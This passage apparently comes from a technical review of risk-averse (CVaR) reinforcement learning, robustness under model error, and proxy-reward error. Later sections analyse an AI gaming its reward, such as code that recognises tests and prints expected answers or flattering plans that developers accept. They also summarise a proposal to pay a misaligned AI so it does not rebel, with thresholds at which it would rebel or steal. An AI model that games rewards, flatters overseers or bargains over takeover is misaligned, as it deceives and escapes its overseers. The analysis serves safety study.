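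Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the nested approach. At each step, their agent averages over the randomness within each model and applies a coherent risk measure across models. They prove that the result equals a worst case over reweightings of the designer's distribution over models. They build this distribution from a single training environment. When the robot moves from s to s′, the algorithm generates models in which each coordinate moves up to 20% more or less. A coordinate that did not move in the training data stays fixed in every generated model, so the distribution has no spread there, much like the model of the tunnel.

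Queeney and Benosman tested the method on five simulated control tasks with limits on unsafe behaviour, under altered physics. Policies from standard safe reinforcement learning met the safety limit in 51% of the tests. Averaging over the imagined models raised this to 74%, and the risk-averse version reached 80%. Most of the gain came from training on varied models, and risk aversion added six percentage points. On one task, the risk-averse version was slightly less safe than the average-based one. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that their agent's robustness depends on the "user-defined choices" of the distribution and the risk measure.

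Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, replace explicit models with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a full distribution of returns. They pool these distributions and optimise the CVaR of the pool. They prove (Theorem 1) that, for costs, the pooled CVaR is at least the average of the members' CVaRs, so disagreement counts against an action. If one network predicts that the bridge always costs 10 and another that it always costs 100, then at α = 0.1 the average CVaR is 55 and the pooled CVaR is 100. If both predict 10, there is no added penalty, even if both are wrong. Stachowicz and Levine expect the networks to disagree about unfamiliar situations because training makes them agree only on the data, and they add a term that widens the predicted distributions for untried actions. On a tenth-scale rally car, the method more than halved the number of failures during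 training and raised the final speed by over 10%.

Newer work aims to make the caution fade at the right rate. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply nested CVaR to a posterior over transition probabilities and prove that the resulting pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Applying a one-step version to the bridge shows the improvement over a fixed set. With 20 blockages in 1,000 crossings, the CVaR over the posterior at α = 0.1 is about 12.5. With 20,000 in a million it is about 11.8, whereas the outcome CVaR is 28 for both logs. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the family of models considered. In the tabular case, this family contains every possible table of transition probabilities between the listed states, but it cannot represent an unlisted state or a danger that depends on unrecorded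 history.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* that an agent that stays cautious may never collect the data that would resolve its uncertainty. They replace CVaR with a quantile of the posterior. The agent starts with a pessimistic quantile and shifts to higher ones over time, especially for actions it has seldom tried. They prove that the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so the average shortfall per interaction tends to zero.

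Designers can also control the risk from chance outcomes and the risk from a wrong model separately. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a general convex loss within each model and applies a coherent risk measure to that loss across the posterior. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the CVaR of an agent's cumulative regret, its total shortfall from the best policy, under the least favourable prior over a class of environments. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the designer's prior being right. It does still assume a class of environments, and because it covers regret over many episodes, it allows serious mistakes in the early ones.

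### What choices reveal about fear of a wrong model

Economists have studied the difference between known and unknown odds for decades, mostly through the choices people make. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability model explains both preferences, because red and black from the second urn would each need a probability below one half.

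An agent that minimises the CVaR of outcomes does not share these preferences if its model gives each colour a probability of one half in both urns. If losing a bet costs 100 and winning costs nothing, all four bets have the same cost distribution and a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, so the agent is indifferent between them. An agent that minimises CVaR over models does distinguish the urns. If every composition of the second urn is equally likely, a bet on either colour loses about 95% of the time in the worst tenth of compositions, so this agent rates bets on the second urn at about 95 and bets on the first at 50.

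Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989 to account for preferences like those in Ellsberg's experiment. The decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If utility is linear in money, this rule is the worst-case formula for a coherent risk measure with the sign reversed. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a set of distributions for which the rule reproduces that person's choices.

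Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences* replace the fixed set with the relative-entropy penalty from the dual form of the entropic risk measure. By the same duality, a person with utility u and penalty rate θ who fears that P is wrong ranks bets in exactly the same way as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −exp(−u/θ), who trusts P completely but is more risk-averse.

Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that these two people make the same choices if every available bet depends on events whose probabilities are in doubt. An observer can distinguish them if the choices also include lotteries with known odds, because attitudes to those lotteries reveal u and any additional caution about doubtful events reveals θ. For example, suppose a person has utility linear in money and a penalty rate of 100, and thinks red and black equally likely in Ellsberg's second urn. To escape a bet that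 loses 100 half the time, this person would pay up to 50 if the bet is on the first urn, whose odds are known, and up to 62 if it is on the second. The corresponding expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 62 in both cases, so bets on the second urn alone would not distinguish them.

Multiplier preferences start from a single reference model, whereas the Bayesian agents above have many candidates. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) developed a criterion for a decision-maker who has several models and regards all of them as approximations. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies their framework to game theory and distinguishes *model ambiguity*, which is doubt about which candidate describes the situation best, from *misspecification*, which is the possibility that no candidate describes it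 literally. The criterion handles misspecification by letting an opponent perturb each candidate, subject to a penalty. With a single candidate, the criterion becomes a general form of the penalised worst case. If the decision-maker also has no fear of misspecification, it becomes ordinary expected utility.

In these terms, the posterior-weight lemma deals with ambiguity among the candidates. The possibility of an unlisted flood is misspecification. Guarding against it requires a penalty that lets the opponent add outcomes that every candidate rules out, which relative entropy does not allow.

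All of these theories describe preferences, which limits what their equivalences can establish about robustness. Suppose two engineers watch the CVaR agent take the tunnel. One says that the agent knows the blocking probability is 0.02 and is risk-averse. The other says that it minimises mean cost but guards against the possibility that the blocking probability is 0.2. By the representation theorem, both descriptions fit every choice between routes that the agent could make with this model.

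Suppose the agent has the same model and the same records in two worlds, but the tunnel floods in only one of them. The agent makes the same choice in both, so both descriptions remain correct, even though the tunnel's true mean cost is 20 in one world and 314 in the other. Offering the agent Strzalecki's lotteries would show how strongly it guards against a wrong model. But its answers would be the same in both worlds, so the engineers still could not tell whether the tunnel it was about to enter was the one that floods.

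## Experiments with risk-averse policies under changed conditions

Several research groups have trained risk-averse policies in one simulated world and tested them in an altered one, where they beat ordinary policies, sometimes by a wide margin. The worst-case form of CVaR often does not explain these results.

### Moved obstacles in a grid world

In 2015 Chow and colleagues accompanied their proposition with a test in which a simulated vehicle crosses a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle slips to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the mission. The discount factor is 0.95 per step.

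Chow and colleagues planned two policies on the same map, one risk-neutral and one for CVaR at α = 0.11. To simulate surveying errors, they then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 0.5 probability of moving one cell in a random direction. They ran each policy 20 times on each altered map. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. The average cost of successful runs was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the CVaR policy, a difference of 4%. The difference in distance is larger, because under discounting even an endless route would cost only 20.

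Proposition 1 does not explain the result, because the altered maps lie outside the ambiguity set at every α. At α = 0.11 the set includes models that make a trajectory up to nine times as likely as it is under the nominal model, so it covers a vehicle that slips more often. No model in the set has a moved obstacle, because entering a cell that is free on the planning map has zero nominal probability of ending the mission, and reweighting leaves that probability at zero. The moved obstacle could also be described as a change in the cost of entering the cell, but the proposition holds the cost function fixed.

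A more likely cause is that the CVaR policy keeps its distance from obstacles because its model includes slips. If the four neighbouring cells are equally likely, a vehicle beside an obstacle slips into it with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125 per step. The CVaR objective can weight such a collision up to nine times more heavily than the mean does, which makes a longer detour worthwhile. With one free cell in between, a collision takes two consecutive slips towards the obstacle, which has a probability of about 0.00016.

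The same free cell also protects against a one-cell error in the map. An obstacle next to the route moves onto it with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/8. A route that passes three such obstacles would be blocked on 1 − (7/8)³ = 33% of maps, close to the risk-neutral policy's failure rate. If there is a free cell in between, the obstacle can at most end up next to the route, and the vehicle still has to slip to hit it.

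This is a reconstruction, but the protection depends on the slips in the planning model. Without them, every policy has a single possible cost, so CVaR equals that cost at every α and both planners look for the shortest route. Setting α to 0.11 then gives no protection against the errors in the map, which are the same as before. The original vehicle was protected because its model included slips, a different hazard with the same remedy.

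A one-cell margin would not help if an obstacle had moved two cells towards the route, or if a surveying error had shifted the whole map by five cells. It also would not help against an obstacle missing from the map, which could be anywhere. The longer route may be slightly worse in that case, because it passes through more cells.

The comparison also omits a risk-neutral planner with a larger collision penalty or with every obstacle drawn one cell wider. Either might have done as well as the CVaR planner. Because of the discounting, a collision after 40 steps brings the total cost to only 22.6, compared with 18 or 19 for reaching the destination, so the penalty gave the risk-neutral planner little incentive to avoid late collisions. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty low partly because a higher one would have slowed the computation.

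### An error in the planning method

The cautious vehicle's policy may also have failed to minimise CVaR. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues prove that the dynamic programming method of Chow and colleagues can miss the best policy, however finely it divides the range of risk levels. Their result contradicts two theorems in Chow and colleagues' 2015 paper.

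The method relies on the recursive formula for CVaR, in which the opponent's weights change the risk level at each step. The formula is correct for a fixed policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that the opponent's weights stay within the overall budget, because the current risk level, which is α times the product of the weights so far, never exceeds 1. However, CVaR requires the agent to commit to a policy before the opponent chooses the weights, and the algorithm picks the best action for each risk level after the opponent has set it. The agent can therefore respond to the opponent's choice, which can make the computed cost too low.

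A small example shows the error. Let α = 0.5, and suppose a journey leads with equal probability to a road that costs 10 or to a junction. At the junction, the left road always costs 20, and the right road costs 50 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. An agent that plans to turn left has a CVaR of 20. An agent that plans to turn right has a CVaR of

(0.15 × 50 + 0.35 × 10) / 0.5 = 22.

Choosing between the roads at random gives a CVaR no better than 20, but the recursive method reports a CVaR of 17.5. It assigns the junction a risk level of 0.75, at which both roads have a CVaR of 20, so it treats them as equally good. The agent may therefore turn right, which gives a CVaR of 22 instead of the reported 17.5.

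The failure counts from the grid world are still valid measurements of two policies. But premise (2) requires the policy labelled "CVaR" to be the one that minimises CVaR, which it may not be, and the computed value may be too low to serve as a bound. Hau and colleagues note that other researchers adopted the method, including Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes in their Bayesian planner. Algorithms that track the accumulated cost instead of the risk level do not have this problem.

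### Simulated robots with altered physics

Later experiments mostly use simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) trained policies on three such tasks and then added random noise to the motor commands to imitate imperfect actuators. They tested each policy on 1,000 trajectories at several noise levels, with five training runs per setting. Their only baseline was the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm.

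On BipedalWalker, every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On the other two tasks, the best risk level varied. Singh and colleagues define α the other way round, so 0 is risk-neutral. Their best setting for HalfCheetah was 0.1, which averages the worst 90% of returns and is only mildly risk-averse. For Walker2d it was 0.5, which averages the worst half.

The risk-averse policies also had higher mean returns without noise. Under unchanged conditions, no policy can have a higher mean return than the best risk-neutral policy, so the risk-neutral learner had evidently not found that policy. At least part of the gain therefore came from better learning, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from robustness to noise.

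Foffano and colleagues trained agents for 1.5 million steps on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator with fixed physics, then tested them under changes to quantities such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. Two of their baselines, domain randomisation and M2TD3, train on a stated range of physical parameters. Domain randomisation draws the parameters at random and maximises the average return, while M2TD3 trains against the worst parameters in the range. They also tested CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to the standard algorithm PPO, and PolyGRAD, the generative method that their own algorithm extends. Their algorithm matched or beat all of these in most of the altered conditions, though its performance fell under some extreme changes.

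The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative, because the main difference between the two methods is the bias towards low-return trajectories. PolyGRAD did slightly better on the Hopper task with normal physics and worse when the physics changed. This is good evidence that training on low-return trajectories helped.

The experiment by Foffano and colleagues is weaker evidence for the duality argument because its ambiguity set is built around a trajectory generator, including the generator's mistakes. The generator starts from random noise and refines it in many steps, each with a normally distributed error, so it can give positive probability to motions that the simulator's physics would never produce. Foffano and colleagues say that some of their generated trajectories come from "unexplored regions of the domain". The algorithm pushes each step towards low returns while keeping the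 density ratio, relative to the generator, within 1/α. A CVaR set built around the training simulator would exclude the motions that the simulator can't produce.

The generated trajectories are also only ten steps long and start from states the agent has visited. The opponent's budget therefore applies to each short segment, whereas Proposition 1 has one budget for the whole episode. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their agent fails under extreme changes because the generator rarely produces the trajectories relevant to those changes.

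### CVaR training against training on a stated set

CVaR had mixed results against other methods in the same experiments. With normal physics, CPPO had a lower average return than plain PPO on four of the five tasks, for example 2,596 against 2,999 on Hopper, although the uncertainty on most of these figures is large. M2TD3 also did badly in several tasks, but when Foffano and colleagues doubled the training data for the baselines that learn without a generator, it beat their own algorithm on Walker under altered physics. Their algorithm also used far more computing than CPPO and PPO, training for almost four days on a data-centre GPU while the other two each took about half an hour on a laptop.

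A worst-case method may score poorly because of trouble in training. M2TD3 scored only 362 on Hopper with normal physics, so it had hardly learned the task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. An adversary, a second agent that learns to disturb the first, can keep knocking a simulated walker into positions from which it learns little. Wu and colleagues changed the adversary's reward so that it disturbed the walker less when the walker was already unstable. The walker's returns rose and varied less between training runs, while an adversary that disturbed it more at those moments made training much less stable.

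*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) directly compares its method, RAPO, with four baselines. RAPO makes training harder in two ways, each limited by a relative-entropy budget. It shifts probability towards bad next states, and it gives more weight to the simulators where the policy does worst, from a collection with varied physics. The baselines are PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, an adversarial method called RARL, and Rajeswaran and colleagues' EPOpt, which is the CVaR method in the comparison.

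In the harder task, a quadrotor must move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. During training, the load weighs up to 0.25 kg and the cable is up to 0.5 m long. In the altered test, the load is 0.5 kg, the cable is 1 m, and the random forces on the vehicle can be twice as large.

| Method | Crashes, altered conditions | Tracking error, altered conditions (cm) | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) |
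|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

EPOpt crashed more often than plain domain randomisation (16% against 12%), so here CVaR-style training did worse than averaging over varied simulators. But the difference is too small to support much. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 episodes, and four percentage points is less than one episode in 20. Neither rate gives a whole number of crashes in 20 episodes, so the figures must involve some averaging. EPOpt's slightly lower tracking error is also weak evidence in its favour, because the errors cover only the episodes without a crash.

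A much larger drop, from 40% to 12%, came from varying the simulators at all, with no risk aversion.

On a simulated walker, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. PPO's returns collapsed outside the training range, and EPOpt was conservative. RAPO stayed close to PPO within the range and declined only modestly outside it. Removing either of RAPO's two kinds of pressure reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most. Raising friction above its normal value did not change the forces on the walker, so every method's curve is flat there and that part of the sweep does not test robustness.

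### Robust classifiers that turn out to be ordinary

In classification, a worst-case objective may favor the same classifier as the ordinary error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied classifiers trained for the worst case over all distributions within a fixed *f-divergence* of the training data. These divergences, which include relative entropy, measure how far the ratio of two distributions' densities departs from 1. Hu and colleagues proved that, when each prediction counts only as right or wrong, the worst-case objective ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. They had expected the worst-case training to produce a classifier suited to shifted data.

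This is because the opponent can raise the error only by putting more weight on the misclassified examples. How far the error can rise therefore depends only on the fraction of examples the classifier gets wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.1, classifiers with error rates of 3% and 5% have CVaRs of 0.3 and 0.5, so the one with the lower average error also has the lower CVaR.

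In practice, programmers train classifiers with a smooth substitute for the error count, and for that substitute the worst case and the average do differ. Hu and colleagues show that this may not help. Any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which penalizes large errors more. For common loss functions, robust training still fits the classifier to the training distribution but makes it more sensitive to outliers.

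Hu and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the opponent. The designer sorts the data into groups, such as by class or place of collection, and the opponent may change the proportions of the groups but not the weights of examples within them. They ran 12 comparisons on standard datasets and measured the worst-case error under such changes. The unrestricted robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one in nine of them. The group-based classifier had the lowest error in 11 and tied with the ordinary one in the other. On a letter-recognition dataset, for example, the worst-case errors were 36.6% for the ordinary classifier, 34.7% for the unrestricted robust one and 22.5% for the group-based one, but the group-based classifier had a higher error on unshifted data, 19.3% against 14.3%. It also had an advantage because its designers knew what kind of shift to expect.

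Zhai and colleagues proposed another solution, choosing at random among several classifiers. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two of them fail on the same example. Any one of them used alone is always wrong on its worst tenth of examples. A random choice among the five is wrong at most 20% of the time on any example, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, while its average accuracy is still 90%. The calculation averages each example's error over the random choice before taking the worst tenth, much as CVaR over models first averages within each model.

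Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, proved that the coincidence extends well beyond CVaR. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, minimising the error rate also minimises every quantile of the loss, the entropic risk measure and a broad class of related criteria. For two-class classification, Holland also identified conditions under which the coincidence persists for some of these criteria even with a smooth substitute loss.

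The same algebra applies to a task that either succeeds or fails. If Chow and colleagues had scored each run as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CVaR at α = 0.11 and the mean would have given the same ranking of policies with collision probabilities below 0.11. Their two vehicles behaved differently because the cost combined distance with collisions, and CVaR weighted the two differently than the mean did. Raising the collision penalty under a risk-neutral objective also changes that weighting.

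### How far the test results extend

The altered grid-world maps are independent draws from a stated process, so the results support a bound on the failure rate for new maps drawn the same way. But the 20 runs on each map share its obstacles, and one obstacle on the route can make nearly all of them fail, so the risk-neutral policy's 120 failures could have come from six maps. With the 20 maps as the sample, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, puts the CVaR policy's failure rate below 29% with 95% confidence. Treating all 400 runs as independent would have given a bound of about 7%.

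The quadrotor did not crash in 20 episodes, but at the same confidence its true crash rate under the tested conditions could be as high as 14%. This record does not bound the crash rate with a load of 0.6 kg. In the sweeps over mass and friction, the experimenters chose the values and changed one quantity at a time, so the tested conditions are not a random sample. From these sweeps it is reasonable to expect that the policy will cope with similar changes, but they do not provide a failure rate for a robot whose mass and friction are both wrong.

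Knowing why a policy succeeded helps in extending the result to new conditions. If the grid-world vehicle succeeded because of its clearance from obstacles, the relevant quantity is the size of the surveying error in cells, which an engineer can check against the survey's records without using the value of α.

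## Why reweighting outcomes leaves an error in the reward untouched

The grid-world vehicle kept clear of obstacles because its reward function penalised collisions, and collisions really were bad. Premise (4), that the agent received the reward function its designers intended, was true by construction. In practice an agent receives a *proxy reward*, which may differ from what the designers want. Write R̂ for the proxy and R for the intended reward. Because high scores are good, CVaR is now the lowest average over the ambiguity set:

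CVaR_α(R̂) = min { Σ Q(ω) R̂(ω) : Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω }.

The imagined opponent chooses the distribution Q but cannot change any outcome's score, R̂(ω). If every outcome of a policy scores at least 80, the policy's average score is at least 80 under every distribution in the set, even if the designers would rate all of those outcomes at zero. A smaller α enlarges the set without changing the scores. A Wasserstein ball can add new outcomes, but the agent scores those with the same R̂.

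When the true model Q* lies in the set, the best available statement about the expected intended reward is

E_Q*[R] ≥ CVaR_α(R̂) − E_Q*[R̂ − R].

The last term is the average amount by which the proxy overrates what happens. Nothing in the calculation of CVaR limits it.

### A steady score for worthless work

Suppose an agent can do a job honestly or take a shortcut. Honest work scores 100 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, and these scores are accurate. The shortcut always scores 80 but is worth nothing. The agent's probabilities are all correct.

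| Risk level α | CVaR of honest work | CVaR of shortcut | Choice | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 88 | 80 | Honest work | 88 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 80 | Honest work | 88 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 80 | Shortcut | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 80 | Shortcut | 0 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 80 | Shortcut | 0 |

The agent switches to the shortcut once α drops below 0.6. The true model is in the ambiguity set at every α, so premise (3) holds and the bound of 80 on the shortcut's average score is correct. The designers still lose everything the honest work would have earned.

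Risk aversion causes the mistake only when the shortcut's certain score is between 40 and 88. A CVaR agent at α = 0.2 takes the shortcut if that score is above 40, and a risk-neutral agent also takes it if the score is above 88. Bad work can score more steadily than good work. For example, a programmer's honest attempt to fix a hard bug may fail some of the tests, whereas code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers passes every time.

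Now suppose the shortcut is a gamble. It scores 120 if it goes unnoticed, with probability 0.8, and 0 if an inspector catches it. Its mean score is 96, so the risk-neutral agent prefers it to honest work, which scores 88. At α = 0.2 its CVaR is 0, so the CVaR agent does the honest work. Risk aversion prevents the mistake here because the proxy correctly scores a caught shortcut at 0, and CVaR gives that outcome extra weight. The certain shortcut has no correctly scored outcome for CVaR to emphasize.

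Whether the agent cheats depends on how often the inspector catches shortcuts as well as on the risk level. If the inspector catches only one shortcut in ten, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 120)/0.2 = 60, and the agent goes back to cheating. Only a risk level below 0.15 would deter it.

### Known probabilities and a slightly wrong reward

A small error in the reward can be ruinous even if the agent knows every transition probability. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state, reaches a goal, and then starts waiting again. The true rewards for the three states are 0, −1 and a large number M. The proxy reward is wrong only for the intermediate state, where it is M/20. Designers make this kind of error when they mistake a useful step for something good in itself.

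With M = 20 and an average wait of 100 steps, repeating the cycle earns an average proxy reward of 21/102, or about 0.2 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises its long-run proxy reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. CVaR would only strengthen the preference for staying, because staying earns a proxy reward of exactly 1 at every step, whereas the return from the cycle varies with the length of the waits.

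Van Roy connects the example to an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short stretches of play. Those people presumably liked seeing progress towards the key, and the trained agent stalled at the top of the ladder.

Risk-averse training of language models also takes the scores as given. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RA-RLHF, a method that trains a model on a reward score and applies CVaR to the low-reward tail. On the least favourable prompts, the resulting model had a higher average reward than the alternatives. This is an improvement if the score is accurate on those prompts, but the comparison is itself measured in reward, so it cannot reveal text that the reward overrates. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large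 Language Models* (2026) presents a model whose users can change the risk level after training. Changing the level alters how much low scores count, but a bad answer with a high score keeps that score at every setting.

### Can a reward error be a model error?

One could object that an error in the reward is just another error in the model. If the intended reward is observed as part of each outcome, then an agent that expects 80 from the shortcut and receives 0 has made a wrong prediction, which is the kind of error ambiguity sets are designed to handle.

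The redescription is legitimate, but whether it helps depends on what the agent's model contains. Let V be the intended reward, treated as an unknown quantity, so that a full outcome is a pair (ω, v). The agent's model gives each pair the probability P(ω) × P(V = v | ω), and the agent maximises the CVaR of V instead of the CVaR of R̂. In truth, ω occurs with probability Q*(ω) and V always equals R(ω). The true model is in the ambiguity set exactly when

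Q*(ω) ≤ P(ω) × P(V = R(ω) | ω) / α for every outcome ω.

If the agent is right about the probabilities of the outcomes, this requires only that it give the correct value of the reward a conditional probability of at least α at every outcome that can happen.

An agent with an ordinary, fixed reward function is certain that V equals R̂(ω). Wherever the proxy is wrong, the agent assigns probability zero to the correct value, so the condition fails at every α, as in the flooded tunnel example. Calling the reward error a model error only moves the failure from premise (4) to premise (3).

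Suppose instead that the agent thinks the shortcut is worth 80 with probability 1 − w and nothing with probability w. At α = 0.2, the shortcut's CVaR is 80 − 400w for w up to 0.2, and 0 for larger w.

| Weight w on "worthless" | CVaR of shortcut at α = 0.2 | Choice | Is the bound correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Shortcut | No |
| 0.05 | 60 | Shortcut | No |
| 0.15 | 20 | Honest work | No |
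| 0.2 or more | 0 | Honest work | Yes |

A weight just above 0.1 is enough for the agent to choose correctly, but the bound holds only for weights of at least 0.2, as the condition requires. Randomness in the reward is not enough by itself. If the agent expects ratings of the shortcut to vary between 70 and 90, the correct value of 0 still has probability zero. Somebody has to add that value to the model, for example with a posterior or an ensemble over reward functions.

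In the inspector example, CVaR led the agent to the right choice even though it left the reward function unchanged. The shortcut's true expected value of 0 happens to equal its average score under one distribution in the set, the one in which the inspector always catches it. For any single policy, such a distribution exists whenever the true expected value lies between the lowest and highest average scores over the set. This condition doesn't hold for every policy. The certain shortcut's lowest and highest averages are both 80, but its true value is 0.

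### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

One case for risk aversion is based on the expectation that the AI's goal will be wrong. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Each extra dollar would add less utility than the one before, so the AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A footnote in the report's forum edition distinguishes this proposal from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes an agent averse to variation in its training score.

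Their worry is an AI that ends up with some unintended goal, such as making paperclips, and considers rebelling against its developers. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion would succeed half the time. If it is risk-neutral in resources, the developers would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it loyal. Thornley and MacAskill want it to have something close to the utility function

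u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. This utility never exceeds 1, however large w becomes, so an even chance of everything has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will honour a promise to pay x dollars, and that it otherwise gets nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which means x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2.

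An offer with a present value of $394 is therefore enough. That is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

If the AI puts the chance of payment at p and the chance of a successful rebellion at s, the payment has to exceed 100 × ln(p/(p − s)) dollars. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, that is about $70. If p is no higher than s, no payment works when the prize for rebelling is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs may be too sure of success to take a deal. They hope that earlier, weaker AIs will take one and help to align their successors. In the LessWrong thread on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader worried that risk-averse AIs would wait until a takeover was likely to succeed. According to a reply, an AI with this utility function and a secure salary worth $800 would rebel only if it rated its chances above 99.97%.

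These preferences have a worst-case form, because the exponential utility function is the one behind the entropic risk measure, but the argument doesn't use it. The argument depends on the AI's own estimates of its chances of rebelling successfully and of being paid, which may be inaccurate. An AI that is 51% confident of being paid but wrongly puts its chance of a successful rebellion at 60% will refuse any offer, however small its real chance is. The deal also doesn't correct the AI's goal. An AI that wants paperclips will spend its pay on paperclips, and the developers benefit because it has a reason not to rebel.

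Thornley and MacAskill also concede that developers might still reward AIs for cheating on their tasks. They think this matters less for their purposes because an AI that cheats at its work can, in principle, still be risk-averse about money. They say risk aversion itself is easy to reward accurately, since a trainer can calculate which of two gambles has the higher expected utility.

One of their training methods, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, shows that the two matters are separate. The trainer pays the AI according to its reward, on a scale chosen so that the AI's expected utility from money rises in step with its expected return. The AI is then risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about return. It passes up the certain shortcut, which returns 80, for the honest work, which has an expected return of 88. If the faulty reward function rates the shortcut at 90, the AI takes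 the shortcut and the trainer pays it for doing so.

### Work that nobody can check yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed a related objection in the forum discussion. Suppose that developers ask a risk-averse AI for a plan to align a much more powerful successor, and pay $500 if they like the plan. The AI has three options:

- It can rebel, with an even chance of total success or of ending up with nothing.
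- It can offer a flattering plan that the developers will certainly accept. It collects the $500, and the successor later destroys it.
- It can give honest advice, which the developers may reject. In that case it gets no money and the successor destroys it anyway.

A sure $500 was supposed to keep the AI from rebelling, but it also gives the AI a reason to flatter the developers. Byrnes argued that adjusting the degree of risk aversion cannot fix this. Honest advice is worse for the AI than rebellion unless the developers are more than 50% likely to accept it. Like the certain shortcut, flattery reliably earns a reward for worthless work.

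Thornley replied that the objection assumes the wrong payment scheme. Under his and MacAskill's proposal, the AI earns its basic pay for following instructions without doing anything suspicious, whether or not the developers adopt its plan. It can also earn a bonus later, once people can judge the work. Honest advice therefore earns the same $500 as flattery, plus a chance of the bonus. Delaying payment raises the price only modestly. For an AI that has 51% confidence in payment and discounts at 10% a year, the offer rises from $394 to about $633 if the developers pay after five years.

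The AI must also prefer giving honest advice to rebelling. In a further reply, Thornley worked through a pessimistic case in which honest advice ends in catastrophe 99% of the time and rebellion has a 50% chance of leaving the AI with nothing. The AI most wants to avoid a catastrophe that comes before it has achieved anything. It therefore prefers honesty if it has at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" its pay, which means using it to achieve something that the catastrophe does not undo. For example, an AI that wants paperclips could make some straight away.

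The reply answers the objection as Byrnes stated it, but it relies on the later judgment being sound. The AI maximises the chance that people survive and approve of its work, and approval is another proxy. If a flattering plan could still fool the judges five years later, it would earn the bonus too. The scheme only gives people more time to find the error in the reward.

Too much risk aversion would bring back the shortcut problem in another form. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI cooperates with the coefficient of 0.01 in the utility function above, but steals if the coefficient is above about 0.07.

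### Tests at higher stakes

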